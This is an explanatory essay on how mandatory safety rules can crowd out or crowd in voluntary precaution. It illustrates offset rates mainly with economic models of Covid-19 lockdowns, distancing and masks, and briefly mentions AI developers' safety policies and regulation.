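# Do mandatory safety rules crowd out voluntary precaution? Lockdowns, social distancing and AI developers

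## What crowding out means and how to measure it

When a government requires people or firms to take a minimum level of care, many of them are already taking some care voluntarily. They may respond by reducing that voluntary care, keeping it the same, or increasing it. Economists call it crowding out when a mandate reduces voluntary precaution, and crowding in when a mandate increases it. How much safety a rule adds depends on whether either happens, and how strongly.

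Epidemics are a useful test of whether mandates crowd out voluntary precaution. In the spring of 2020, millions of people chose every day how far to keep away from others, while governments imposed, changed and lifted orders. *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders* (Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues) reports that 42 US states and territories issued mandatory orders between March 1 and May 31, covering 2,355 of 3,233 counties. Eight more only advised people to stay at home, and six did neither. Start and end dates also varied, and the researchers could track people's movements through location data from mobile devices.

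Economists have also modelled government orders and private responses together. They began to treat precaution as a choice during the HIV epidemic of the 1990s, as McAdams (2020) recounts in *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19*, and Covid-19 set off a second, much larger wave of work. For example, in *Behavioral epidemiology*, Chakrabarti, Krasikov and Lamba (2022) modelled a government that anticipates how people will react when it decides how much work to shut down, and a population that decides how much to socialise.

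Companies that develop advanced AI long relied on voluntary safety policies that set out how they would assess and limit severe risks from their models. They now also face compulsory rules, so the question of whether mandates change voluntary effort applies to them too.

### Substitutes, complements and the offset rate

Let *M* be the precaution the law requires and *V(M)* be voluntary precaution, which is what people or firms do beyond the requirement or where no requirement applies. Total precaution is *M + V(M)*. The two are substitutes if *V* falls as *M* rises and complements if *V* rises too. The mandate backfires when *V* falls by more than *M* rises, because total precaution is then lower than it would have been without the mandate.

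Suppose people take 10 units of precaution without any order, and a mandate adds 4. If voluntary precaution slips to 9, the total is 13, and the mandate has delivered three of its four units. If people respond by doing more, say 11 units, the total is 15. If they drop to 5, the total is 9, and the government would have done better to stay out of it. The offset rate puts these outcomes on one scale. It is the share of the intended gain that cuts in voluntary precaution cancel:

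offset rate = [*V(0) − V(M)*] / *M*

In the example it comes to 25 percent, minus 25 percent and 125 percent respectively. Anything above 100 percent is backfiring.

Energy economists use a closely related measure, the rebound effect. People who buy a more efficient air conditioner may run it for longer, and so save less electricity than engineers calculated. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, use the term "backfire" for cases where better efficiency increases energy use. Backfire seems to be rare. In *The rebound effect is overplayed*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2013) estimate that behavioural responses reduce the intended savings by 5 to 30 percent, and that the total reduction is no more than 60 percent when economy-wide effects are included. These figures are for electricity and fuel, and those for safety may differ, but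 they show that an offset can be real and still fall well short of cancelling the policy's benefits.

The awkward term in the formula is *V(0)*, the precaution that people would have taken with no mandate. Once an order is in force nobody can observe it. Zero is a bad guess. Brotherhood, Kircher and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Age-based Policies for Pandemics*, fitted a model to the US epidemic and compared it with an imaginary one in which nobody changes their behaviour. Voluntary precaution alone cut deaths by 65 percent; voluntary precaution together with the actual lockdown cut them by 80 percent. An analyst who took the imaginary population as the baseline would credit the lockdown with all 80 points, when 65 of them would have come anyway. (The remaining 15 are still worth having: they amount to more than two fifths of the deaths that voluntary precaution had left.)

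Behaviour just before the order is a better guess at what people would have done without it, though it can still be wrong. Moreland and colleagues found that movement fell in almost all counties after a mandatory order began. But in the two weeks after California issued the first state order, movement also fell in places with no order of their own. People were responding to news, school closures and fear of the virus too, so some of the drop after an order would probably have happened anyway.

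Adding *M* to *V* also assumes a common unit, which precautions don't have. In the model by Chakrabarti and colleagues, closing 40 percent of workplaces removes 64 percent of infectious contacts at work, because both people have to be present for a contact to happen and only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, of contacts remain. This makes it hard to compare a percentage of work closed directly with a percentage of dinners cancelled, but their effects on infections can be compared.

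### A floor on something people already do

The simplest mandate sets a floor, *f*, under an action the actor already takes. Let *x\** be the level the actor would choose with no law. An actor below the floor has to move up to it and an actor above it can stay put, so the result is the larger of the two numbers, max(*f*, *x\**). The floor is binding if it is above *x\** and slack if it is below.

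Take a firm that inspects its machines five times a year by its own choice.

| Floor set by law | Inspections above the floor | Total inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 |

When the legal minimum rises from zero to three inspections, the number the firm carries out above the minimum falls from five to two. A researcher who tracked only over-compliance would report that the law had cut the firm's voluntary effort by more than half, even though the firm still carries out five inspections. A drop in over-compliance therefore doesn't prove that the law did harm.

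When a rule sets a floor on something the actor already does, the intended gain in the offset formula has to mean the gain over what the actor was already doing. If all required inspections are counted as new, the formula gives an offset of 100 percent for the floor of 3. But a regulator who knew the firm already did five inspections would have expected no gain from that floor, so there was no gain to cancel. With a floor of 7, the same method gives 5/7, or about 71 percent, even though the firm now does two more inspections than before, which is all this floor could have added.

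Because total precaution is max(*f*, *x\**), it can never drop below *x\**. A floor can therefore backfire only if it lowers *x\**, so that the actor would now choose less precaution than before, or if precaution decreases in actions the rule doesn't cover. Both can happen in an epidemic because of how infection spreads.

### The basic epidemic model

The standard model divides a population into three groups: susceptible people, who can still catch the disease; infected people, who can pass it on; and recovered people, who are immune. Write *S*, *I* and *R* for their shares of the population. *I* is the prevalence of the disease. People meet at random, and the groups change over time as follows:

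- *S*′ = −β*SI*
- *I*′ = β*SI* − γ*I*
- *R*′ = γ*I*

New infections are β*SI*, where β combines how often susceptible and infected people meet with how easily the disease passes between them. Infected people recover at the rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Prevalence rises when the reproduction number, β*S*/γ, is greater than one. This is the average number of people one infected person infects. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1 per day, an infection lasts ten days and each early case leads to three more. Growth stops when only a third of the population is still susceptible, or earlier if people take precautions that lower β. McAdams gives smallpox a reproduction number between 3 and 6. Behaviour that cut transmission by 90 percent would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6, and cases would fall exponentially.

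Someone who stays at home avoids both catching the disease and passing it on. The people this protects don't pay for it, and someone who thinks only of their own health ignores the benefit to them. Economists call such an uncounted effect on others an externality. It is clearest when people are already infected, because being careful no longer benefits them but still protects everyone around them. People do care somewhat about others, and some models include this. Chakrabarti and colleagues estimated that a person treats their own infection as a loss of about a year and a half of wages, and assumed that infecting a stranger weighs a tenth as much, so people in their model still ignore most of the harm to others.

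Left to themselves, then, people take less precaution than would be best for everybody. *Epidemic Spreading and Equilibrium Social Distancing in Heterogeneous Networks* (2020) proves this for a population in which everyone has the same number of contacts. In that population, voluntary distancing always leaves average welfare below the best attainable level. This shortfall in precaution is the usual economic case for a mandate.

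The same link between people also gives them a reason to relax under an order. If an order keeps others at home, prevalence falls, going out becomes less dangerous, and people have less private reason to stay in. McAdams treats this as the standard case, but one person's precaution can also encourage another's. Much of the value of going to an office or a team practice depends on other people being there, so an order that keeps some of them away can make the trip less worthwhile for the rest.

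Because *x\** changes with prevalence, the same floor can bind one month and be slack the next. Philipson (1999) argues in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* that if subsidies for protection arrive late, fear of the disease has already led many people to protect themselves, so the government pays for what they would have done anyway. A late stay-at-home order can be redundant for the same reason.

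### Where crowding out can occur

A mandatory rule can reduce voluntary precaution in the regulated action, in other actions by the same person or firm, in the actions of others, or at a later time. A study that measures only one of these effects can miss the others.

The network model just mentioned is a clear example of crowding out in the regulated action itself. People choose a level of social activity between zero and a maximum that the government sets. A ceiling on activity is a floor on distancing, so each person's distancing is max(*f*, *x\**), except that *x\** now depends on what everyone else does. If a cautious person who was well within the limit before the order starts going out more because the order has made the streets safer, *x\** has fallen. This is real crowding out, unlike the bookkeeping change in the inspection example.

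People also have more than one way to protect themselves. *Nash SIR* (2020), also by McAdams, distinguishes avoidance (keeping away from public places) from vigilance (taking care while there). More of either leads to less of the other. A rule that made everyone wear a mask could thus bring some people back into crowded shops, but a survey of mask-wearing would show only that more people wore masks. McAdams reports a related result by the economists Salanié and Treich. If staying at home protects others while vigilance protects only oneself, a government could improve matters by taxing vigilance, since people would then stay at home more. The loss from crowding out need not outweigh the gain from a rule. When Chakrabarti and colleagues enlarged the share of contacts under the government's control, people distanced less in their social lives, yet deaths fell.

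Vaccination shows how a mandate on some people changes the effort of others. Most compulsory programmes cover only part of a population, and Philipson writes total vaccination as

*f* + (1 − *f*)*D*

where *f* is here the share of people whom the programme covers and *D* is the share of everyone else who choose to be vaccinated. Raising *f* adds people who would not have come forward by themselves. It also lowers prevalence, and with it *D*. Suppose half the population would get vaccinated with no programme, and the government then makes vaccination compulsory for 40 percent. If *D* stayed at one half, coverage would rise from 50 to 70 percent. If *D* slips to 40 percent, coverage reaches only 64. The programme has delivered 14 of the expected 20 points, an offset rate of 30 percent. Philipson suggests that something like this may help to explain why so few American children were vaccinated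 before they reached school, where vaccination was compulsory, though he offers it only as one possible interpretation.

Such a response is not necessarily bad. In the lockdown that Brotherhood and colleagues calculate to be best, the restrictions fall mainly on the young, who face little personal danger and so take few voluntary precautions. The old, who had been staying home, then go out more, and this drop in their voluntary precaution is part of the policy's purpose.

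*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models an AI industry in which one company builds a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use. It finds that a weak safety rule on the adapting company alone can leave the technology less safe than no rule would. Suitable standards on both companies can make it safer.

Later effort is the easiest to overlook. A mandate that works lowers prevalence, which gives people less reason to be careful, so the outbreak can flare up again. Philipson concludes that early success in public health makes a disease progressively harder to eradicate. Of the roughly forty vaccines on the market when he wrote, only the smallpox vaccine had eliminated its target disease. The size of the measured offset therefore depends on how long the measurement continues. Moreland and colleagues compared the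 28 days before an order with the 28 days after it began. That window is sensible for measuring the immediate response, but it can end before falling case numbers have had much time to make people less careful.

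## Epidemic models: how much people distance without an order

Nobody can observe how much people would have distanced without orders, so economists calculate it. They work out how much one person would distance, given what everybody else does, and look for a pattern of behaviour that nobody has a reason to depart from, called the laissez-faire equilibrium. In all the models, people left to themselves distance a great deal, but results differ on whether they distance too little or, at some stages, too much.

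### How one person decides

In *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2020) model distancing as a choice of activity level *a*, where 1 is normal life and 0.6 means 40 percent less shopping, commuting and meeting friends. Activity brings income and pleasure but takes effort, and its net benefit, log *a* − *a* + 1, is highest at *a* = 1. The benefit of a little more activity is therefore 1/*a* − 1, which is zero at normal activity and grows as a person cuts back, because people give up the outings they value least first.

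In an epidemic, going out also carries a risk. A susceptible person catches the disease at the rate β*aAI*, where *A* is how active everyone else is and β and *I* are, as before, the transmission rate and the prevalence. Let *L* be what the person loses by becoming infected. The person adds activity until the benefit of a little more equals the extra risk times the loss:

1/*a* − 1 = β × *A* × *I* × *L*

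The full rule also allows for the chance that someone already has the disease without knowing it, but this changes little while prevalence is low. Everyone in the model is alike, so in equilibrium *a* equals *A*. The table below uses the paper's transmission rate of 0.443 per day and an illustrative loss of 100 units, or about $12,300 at the paper's exchange rate.

| Prevalence | Activity, percent of normal | Reproduction number while nearly everyone is susceptible |
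|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | 96 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 75 | 1.7 |
| 2.6% | 59 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 48 | 0.7 |

People distance more as prevalence rises because each outing becomes more dangerous. But distancing increases less than proportionally, because people value their remaining outings more as they cut back, and other people's caution makes those outings safer.

The loss *L* is smaller than the full harm of the disease, because someone who avoids infection today may catch it next month anyway. Farboodi and colleagues put the full expected harm of an infection at about $24,000, which is a 0.62 percent risk of death times a $3.9 million value of a life. Rachel (2020), in *An Analytical Model of Covid-19 Lockdowns*, finds that staying healthy becomes more valuable as the epidemic nears its end, because a person who has escaped infection until then has a good chance of escaping it altogether.

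In Rachel's model, everyone knows their own health status and thinks only of themselves, so only susceptible people distance. Farboodi and colleagues assume instead that people don't know they are infected until they recover, because so much Covid-19 spread before symptoms appeared or without any. Infected people in their model distance too, since they think they might still catch the virus.

Whether people react to the first few cases depends on how much they lose by cutting back their activity slightly. Here they lose almost nothing, so everyone cuts back slightly as soon as there is any risk. Phelan and Toda (2021), in *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement*, assume that even a small cut is a real loss, and prove that nobody takes precautions below a certain prevalence. In Rachel's model, each further cut is as great a loss as the last, and susceptible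 people go abruptly from normal life to heavy distancing when prevalence reaches a threshold.

### Why the reproduction number settles near one

Infectious contacts are proportional to the square of activity, as in the example of the closed workplaces, so the reproduction number is 3.1 × *a*² × *S*. At the start of the epidemic, when *S* is close to one, the reproduction number falls to one if people cut activity to 57 percent of normal. With the numbers in the table, they do so when prevalence is about 3 percent. Infections rise when prevalence is below that level, because people are more active, and fall when it is above, because people are less active.

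In the laissez-faire equilibrium that Farboodi and colleagues calculate, the reproduction number drops below one in early May 2020 and never falls below 0.935 after that. Infections decline only slowly because people go out more as the danger recedes.

The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Jones used deaths to estimate the reproduction number in 88 countries, states and cities. On average, once the number fell below one, it stayed close to one, as in the model. That pattern doesn't show how much of the restraint was voluntary, because many of these places had orders, and in the model the number also stays near one under the best government policy. Rachel's somewhat better argument is that the epidemic took a similar path in countries with quite different policies.

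In Flavio Toxvaerd's *Equilibrium Social Distancing* (2020), as Phelan and Toda summarise it, susceptible people either don't distance at all or distance just enough to hold prevalence at a target peak. Rachel attributes this constant prevalence to the simplifying assumption that the value of staying healthy doesn't change over time. Without this assumption, people tolerate less and less infection, and prevalence gradually falls.

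More recent work models the epidemic explicitly as a game and examines whether it has only one equilibrium. If it had several, the model couldn't be used to predict how much people would distance without an order. *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (2026) studies a disease from which nobody recovers, over a fixed period and with a particular form of distancing cost. It proves that every equilibrium has two phases, first without distancing and then with it. It also reports a 2025 proof that the equilibrium is unique in the standard model with no end date, in which behaviour depends only on how many people are infected now and how many will never catch the disease.

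*Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* (2025) notes that its equilibrium, though unique, requires people to know the present and future course of the epidemic perfectly and to adjust immediately. The prediction could therefore be wrong, and the paper offers it only as a guide to the size of the voluntary response.

### The United States in spring 2020

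Farboodi and colleagues set their model to match the early American epidemic. In it, infections grow by 30 percent a day if nobody reacts, an infected person is infectious for a week on average, and people expect a cure after a year and a half. The simulation starts on March 13, 2020, when the US government declared a national emergency.

If nobody changed their behaviour, prevalence would peak above 31 percent after 36 days. In the laissez-faire equilibrium, it peaks at 2.6 percent after 50 days. Deaths by July 1 fall from 1,925,000 to 564,000, a reduction of 70 percent. Part of this reduction is delay, because many infections under laissez-faire are still to come in July, when the epidemic would be nearly over if nobody responded. Over the whole epidemic, expected health costs fall by 46 percent.

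The fall in activity is the best test of the model because the researchers didn't use activity data to choose its parameters. The model predicts a drop of up to 40 percent, and their phone-location measures mostly show declines of 40 to 50 percent. Much of the decline came before formal orders. In the week after March 13, when few Americans were under a stay-at-home order, visits to shops and recreation venues fell by 34 percentage points and workplace attendance fell by 29.

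People in the model cut their activity too slowly, by only 1.6 percent in that first week and a further 31 percent over the next three weeks. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that people may have overestimated the risk at first, or may have been trying to protect others. Either would mean the simple rule understates voluntary precaution early in an epidemic, when a government is deciding whether to act.

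Actual deaths by July 1 were about 129,000, far below the laissez-faire figure. The researchers attribute the gap to some combination of altruism and mandatory distancing, but the model can't separate the two.

They also convert the whole epidemic into an expected cost per person.

| Behaviour | Health cost | Cost of lost activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | $21,223 | $0 | $21,223 |
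| Laissez-faire | $11,374 | $1,277 | $12,652 |
| Optimal policy | $860 | $7,227 | $8,087 |
| Permanent suppression until a cure | $78 | $8,334 | $8,412 |

Going from no reaction to the optimal policy saves about $13,100 per person, and private distancing without an order achieves roughly two thirds of that. The optimal policy achieves the remaining third by lowering the cost per person from $12,700 to $8,100, a saving worth more than a tenth of a year's consumption to each American.

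### What a planner would do differently

Economists compare the equilibrium with what a planner would choose, meaning an imagined government that sets everyone's activity to maximize total welfare. In this model the planner knows no more than the people do about who is infected, but it counts effects on others that they ignore. A person who goes out 1 percent more raises their own risk by 1 percent. If everyone goes out 1 percent more, infections rise by about 2 percent, because both people in each meeting are more active. The planner also counts the harm when an infected person passes the disease on.

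If people cared about infecting a stranger as much as about being infected themselves, they would choose the same level of activity as this planner. If they are only partly altruistic, they choose a level between the planner's and the purely selfish one.

The planner also acts earlier, cutting activity by about 40 percent on the first day. Private individuals carry on as normal until about one person in a thousand is infected, because they have almost no reason to stay at home while prevalence is very low. Early restraint is well worthwhile because the first small cuts in activity do little harm and infections multiply fast. It pushes the peak back by almost a year and lowers it to 0.07 percent. But because few people become immune, the restrictions have to last for years if no cure appears.

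Delaying infections helps because people may never catch the disease if a cure arrives first. When Farboodi and colleagues doubled the expected wait for a cure to about three years, the gain from the optimal policy fell from roughly $4,600 to $2,200 per person, and the planner let an initial wave of infections through. With no cure, deaths under the two regimes would be similar and the planner's restrictions would cost far more.

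### Effects on others now and later

Phelan and Toda divide the effects on others that individuals ignore into two externalities. The static externality is the effect of a person's activity on other people's risk of infection today. The dynamic externality is its effect on the future course of the epidemic, and therefore on everyone's later risk. The two can work in opposite directions. Someone who goes out more may infect others this week, but if they catch the disease and recover, they can't infect anyone next month.

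To isolate the static externality, Phelan and Toda imagine a government that can intervene only for a moment and must take future prevalence as given. They prove that this government wants activity to be at least half, and never more than, the level people choose for themselves. The gap is proportional to the number of people who are infected without knowing it, because the lockdown in their model applies to undiagnosed people. If tests caught every infection, undiagnosed people couldn't infect anyone, so confining them would bring no immediate benefit to others.

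A government that can enforce its rules indefinitely also has to weigh the dynamic externality, and its best policy then depends on when people expect a vaccine. If they expect one within about a year, the best policy restrains activity earlier, more gradually and for longer than people would by themselves. But if such a government took over in the middle of an epidemic that had run without restrictions, it would at some points want people to go out more.

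If the vaccine is a century away, the epidemic can end only through herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that infections fall even if everyone lives normally. The planner encourages activity before that point and restrains it afterwards. This makes the epidemic shorter, and fewer people die because fewer catch the disease after herd immunity.

Phelan and Toda find that the best lockdown reduces the total welfare loss by less than 10 percent compared with no government intervention, while the reduction is 36 percent in the model by Farboodi and colleagues. Phelan and Toda assume a less deadly disease, with a fatality rate of 0.27 percent instead of 0.62 percent, which probably explains part of the difference. When Farboodi and colleagues halved the cost of an infection in their own model, the reduction fell to about 15 percent.

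### When people distance too much

Rachel argues that private distancing can start too early and last too long. In the basic version of the model, there is never a vaccine or a cure, and a general lockdown is too expensive to keep forever. The epidemic therefore continues until the population reaches herd immunity. If each case initially leads to 2.5 others, at least 60 percent of the population has to catch the disease, which sets the minimum number of deaths.

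Cautious people come close to that minimum without an order, but very slowly. They hold infections down, which delays immunity, so an epidemic that would have ended in about 20 weeks lasts about 200. Each person benefits from lowering their own risk today, but together they mostly delay infections by years, and everyone spends longer in isolation. Rachel's planner lets infections climb at first, then imposes a short, complete lockdown so that the epidemic ends at herd immunity without overshooting it. This reduces deaths only slightly compared with laissez-faire, and the main benefit is that normal life returns years sooner.

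Rachel adds a fiscal reason for the same conclusion. People who stay at home receive government support and pay less tax, but they don't consider the debt everyone has to repay later.

The argument covers only the caution of susceptible people. People who know they are infected always take too little precaution, and Rachel finds that a government should isolate them from the start if it can identify them. Rachel also warns against applying the late lockdown directly. If hospitals can be overwhelmed, high infection rates kill more people, and the best lockdown starts earlier and lasts longer, much closer to what people choose for themselves. If a vaccine is sure to arrive soon enough, it is best to suppress the disease until then.

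Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2025), in *A tractable model of epidemic control and equilibrium dynamics*, find that people are too active at the start of an epidemic, when the government should cut activity by about 38 percent. Once roughly 10 percent of the population has caught the disease, people become too cautious, and the government should promote activity through subsidies or tax cuts, which the paper calls an "inverse lockdown". One of the paper's examples is Britain's scheme to encourage eating in restaurants in August 2020. The whole policy is worth about $2,500 per person, and a third of this comes from the inverse lockdown.

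This result depends more on how the model treats immunity than on a distant vaccine, since the expected wait is a year and a half, the same as in Farboodi and colleagues' model. Unless a cure arrives, 88 percent of the population eventually catches the disease whatever anyone does, so restraint can only postpone infections. Households also weigh only today's risk and ignore the private benefit of later immunity, which makes them more cautious. When Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt added tests that tell some people they have had the disease, people took this benefit into account and became more active early in the epidemic.

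| Model | Expected wait for a vaccine or cure | Infections if none arrives | Private distancing compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farboodi and colleagues | 1.5 years | Reach herd immunity, very slowly under the best policy | Too late and too brief |
| Phelan and Toda | 1 year | Reach herd immunity | Mostly too little |
| Phelan and Toda | 100 years | Reach herd immunity | Too much before herd immunity, too little after |
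| Rachel | None expected | Reach herd immunity | Too early and too long |
| Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt | 1.5 years | 88 percent, whatever people do | Too little, then too much |

The models conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The optimal policies of Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt and of Farboodi and colleagues are practically the same until about 3 percent of the population has caught the disease. After that, the result depends on whether people who put off infection may avoid it altogether. They may if a vaccine is likely to come in time, and in that case people take too little precaution on their own. If nearly everyone will catch the disease eventually, caution mainly prolongs the epidemic.

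Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the case for more distancing was stronger than the case for less. Vaccines did later arrive, and hospitals had limited capacity. Immunity also faded, so a population that rushed to herd immunity would have lost it. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt find that when repeated waves are a threat, the best lockdown lasts until about a third of the population has caught the disease, instead of a tenth.

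Whether crowding out is harmful also depends on whether people distance too little or too much without an order. If they distance too little, any voluntary caution that an order displaces is a loss to weigh against its benefits. If they already distance too much, an order that makes them distance more does harm even if nobody relaxes in response, and some relaxation would be an improvement.

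## Epidemic models: how private distancing responds to a lockdown

An order changes the risks people face, so they rarely keep distancing exactly as before. Their response depends on whether the order limits how much anyone goes out, makes each contact less risky, or closes one part of life, such as work, and leaves people to decide about the rest. In the models, an order can backfire from its first day only if it makes each contact less risky.

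### A cap on activity

In the network model from *Epidemic Spreading and Equilibrium Social Distancing in Heterogeneous Networks*, described earlier, people choose how active to be, up to a cap. They base this choice on how much infection they expect among their contacts, and in equilibrium their choices produce exactly that amount. The paper proves that there is at most one such equilibrium, so the same cap cannot lead to two different equilibrium outcomes.

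If everyone is alike, people cannot offset a binding cap on activity while it lasts. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, with the illustrative loss of 100 units from an infection, people choose 59 percent of normal activity when prevalence is 2.6 percent. A cap of 50 percent brings them down to 50. If prevalence then drops to 0.1 percent, they would like to return to 96 percent, but the cap holds them at 50 until the government lifts it. At a prevalence of 5 percent, people already keep to 48 percent, so the same cap changes nothing.

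In real populations, which are mixed, a cap does cause crowding out. Suppose half the population is young and half is vulnerable. If everyone else lived normally, a young person would give up 20 percent of normal activity and a vulnerable person would give up all of it. Both cutbacks shrink in proportion to the fall in other people's activity. Without an order, the young settle at 88 percent of normal activity and the vulnerable at 38 percent, for an average of 62.5 percent.

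Now the government caps activity at 60 percent. The young reduce their activity to 60 percent, and the vulnerable, who were well below the cap, increase theirs to 47 percent because going out is safer. Average activity falls to 53 percent. It would have fallen to 49 percent if the vulnerable had not changed their behavior, so the offset rate is about a third. At first the vulnerable run a slightly higher risk of infection, because the increase in their outings outweighs the drop in risk per outing. But total contacts fall by 27 percent, so prevalence will be lower from then on.

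Dasaratha (2020), in *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses*, models a population in which people differ in health risk and shows that those at high risk may stop going out altogether near the peak. A cap on their activity then has no effect, however strict it is. They also start going out again late, because someone who has stayed at home for months is very likely still susceptible and so worries more about infection than before. They wait until prevalence among the young is lower than it was when they withdrew.

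A cap that applies to everyone can also leave people worse off than no order, according to earlier work by the economist Eli Fenichel that Phelan and Toda cite. If the government can't tell susceptible, infected and recovered people apart, it has to restrict them all alike. This keeps recovered people at home, even though their presence makes public places safer for others.

### Old and young under the same lockdown

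Brotherhood and colleagues quantify how the vulnerable respond to a lockdown. In their model, the lockdown works like a tax on time spent outside the home, at the same rate for old and young. The table shows their results for the United States. Deaths and infections are totals for the 18 months before the vaccine arrives, while hours at home and economic output are for the first year.

| | Nobody changes behaviour | No lockdown | Actual lockdown |
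|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 12.12 | 4.46 | 2.48 |
| Deaths per 1,000 old people | 50.03 | 17.08 | 9.76 |
| Share who have recovered from the disease | 73% | 39% | 20% |
| Extra weekly hours at home, young | 0 | 6.9 | 17.0 |
| Extra weekly hours at home, old | 0 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| Change in output | −1.4% | −5.8% | −13.0% |

The old spend about three fewer hours a week at home under the lockdown than without it, even though the tax applies to them too. They are about a fifth of adults, so this offsets only about 8 percent of the extra hours that the young spend at home. Deaths among the old still fall by 43 percent, because half as many people catch the disease.

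Voluntary precaution does not account for all of the 65 percent reduction in first-year deaths mentioned earlier, because the scenario without a lockdown still includes testing and partial isolation of people who test positive. The model also makes older people somewhat too cautious. Between May and December 2020, they cut their leisure outside the home by 48 percent in the model but by 29 percent in American time-use surveys, so the real drop in their caution may also have been smaller than in the model.

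A further experiment shows how much people relax when prevalence falls. In it, the young fear the disease as much as the old do. If infection rates stayed the same, the young would spend 41 more hours a week at home than normal. But their caution lowers infection rates, so they spend only 22 more. The old also relax, from 12 extra hours to 5. Deaths still fall from 2.48 per 1,000 people to 0.42.

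The best lockdown therefore depends on which groups already fear the disease enough to protect themselves. Brotherhood and colleagues find that a government needs to impose fewer restrictions if a disease is deadly for the young, because this large and active group already takes precautions.

### Making each contact less risky

Masks and better ventilation don't stop people from meeting. They lower the chance that a meeting passes on the disease, which also weakens the reason to avoid it. A simple calculation shows how much of the benefit can disappear. Let *d* be the share of normal activity that a person gives up, and let *m* be the share of the risk in each contact that the order removes. Prevalence is fixed. The person chooses *d* to make the sum of two costs as small as possible:

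*c* × *d*²/2 + β*IL*(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)

The first part is the cost of distancing, where a larger *c* means that distancing is more unpleasant. The second is the expected loss from infection, with β, *I* and *L* as before. The sum is smallest when

*d* = *k*(1 − *m*), where *k* = β*IL*/*c*

Without an order, *m* is zero and the person gives up a share *k* of normal activity. An order that removes 40 percent of the risk per contact also reduces distancing by 40 percent. Relative to normal life without an order, the person's exposure to infection is (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*).

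| Distancing before the order (*k*) | Exposure before | Exposure after, if distancing stays the same | Actual exposure after | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 240% |

The same masks help a population that has barely changed its habits but harm one that is mostly staying at home, because people who have given up most of their activity have the most to resume. Each outing they resume still carries 60 percent of the risk it had without masks.

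The offset rate here is *k*(1 − *m*)/(1 − *k*), which falls as the order becomes more effective. For the most cautious people in the table, an order that removes 40 percent of the risk per contact raises exposure from 0.20 to 0.31. One that removes 75 percent leaves exposure at 0.20, and one that removes 90 percent lowers it to 0.09.

Even when exposure rises, the people who respond this way are better off themselves at the given prevalence. In the last row of the table, the sum of their two costs falls by about a quarter, because they get much of their normal life back. But they harm the people they go on to infect. Dasaratha cites an example by Flavio Toxvaerd in which this harm is large enough to make a safety improvement bad for society overall. Toxvaerd also shows that this can't happen if a planner chooses how active people are.

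The possibility of backfiring depends on how people value their last few outings. The formula above assumes that the sacrifice from each further cut in activity grows steadily. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, it grows faster and faster, so people who hardly go out are reluctant to cut back further and respond less to changes in risk. When everyone is alike, their rule can be written as

1 − *a* = β*a*²*I* × *L*

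The left side is how much people distance, and β*a*²*I* is the rate at which a susceptible person gets infected. With a fixed loss *L*, the two always rise and fall together, so if masks lead people to distance less, they must also have lowered infections. At a prevalence of 2.6 percent, masks that remove 40 percent of the risk per contact raise activity from 59 to 68 percent of normal and cut infections by 21 percent. The offset rate is 47 percent, and in this model it can never reach 100 percent.

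### When safer contacts raise infections

Over a whole epidemic, prevalence also changes. In *Epidemics with Behavior*, Fukuda, Kos and Wolf (2021) model an epidemic in which susceptible people choose their distancing by the formula in the table, which makes distancing proportional to prevalence. They prove that a lower transmission rate always reduces total infections but can raise the peak. Distancing matters most at the peak, when people are frightened. Late in the epidemic, people have little to fear and hardly distance, so the direct effect of safer contacts dominates.

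The size of this effect is easy to work out if people fear the disease enough that nearly everyone is still susceptible at the peak. If the reproduction number starts at 3, prevalence has to rise until susceptible people give up two thirds of their activity, which brings the number down to 1. If masks cut the starting number to 2, they only have to give up half, but each contact is less risky, so prevalence has to be higher for them to distance by a given amount. The peak ends up 12.5 percent higher than without masks. Masks that cut the starting number to 1.2 would lower the peak by more than a third.

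Dasaratha's model gives a more reassuring answer for ordinary Covid-19. Infected people in it don't know that they are infected, so they distance as well, and each person has to give up less to stop the epidemic from growing. Dasaratha proves that a slightly lower transmission rate raises new infections if, and only if,

*C*β × *SI*/(*S* + *I*) > 2*a*

Here *C* is the cost of an infection and *a*, which no longer stands for activity, measures how quickly the benefit of going out declines. The condition means people have cut their activity to less than half of normal. This is the same threshold as in the simpler calculation, where a small improvement backfires once *d* exceeds one half.

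When both sides distance, activity at the peak falls below half only if the initial reproduction number is above about 4, again assuming that nearly everyone is still susceptible. This fits Dasaratha's simulations, in which the disease lasts 14 days on average and people would give up the value of six months of normal activity to avoid it. With a reproduction number of 2.5, an estimate for the original strain of Covid-19, safer contacts always reduce infections. With 7, an estimate for the later delta variant, they raise infections near the peak and for some time after it. But the simulated delta epidemic starts in a population without immunity, whereas many people had already been infected or vaccinated by the time delta spread in 2021. Fukuda and colleagues cite a study by Chernozhukov and others, which found that mask mandates reduced cases and deaths in the United States.

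Dasaratha recommends combining safer contacts with limits on activity when prevalence is high. In the middle row of the table, masks alone lower exposure from 0.50 to 0.42. If an order also kept people at half their normal activity, exposure would fall to 0.30, the full intended reduction. When prevalence is low, people have little distancing to give up, so masks are effective on their own.

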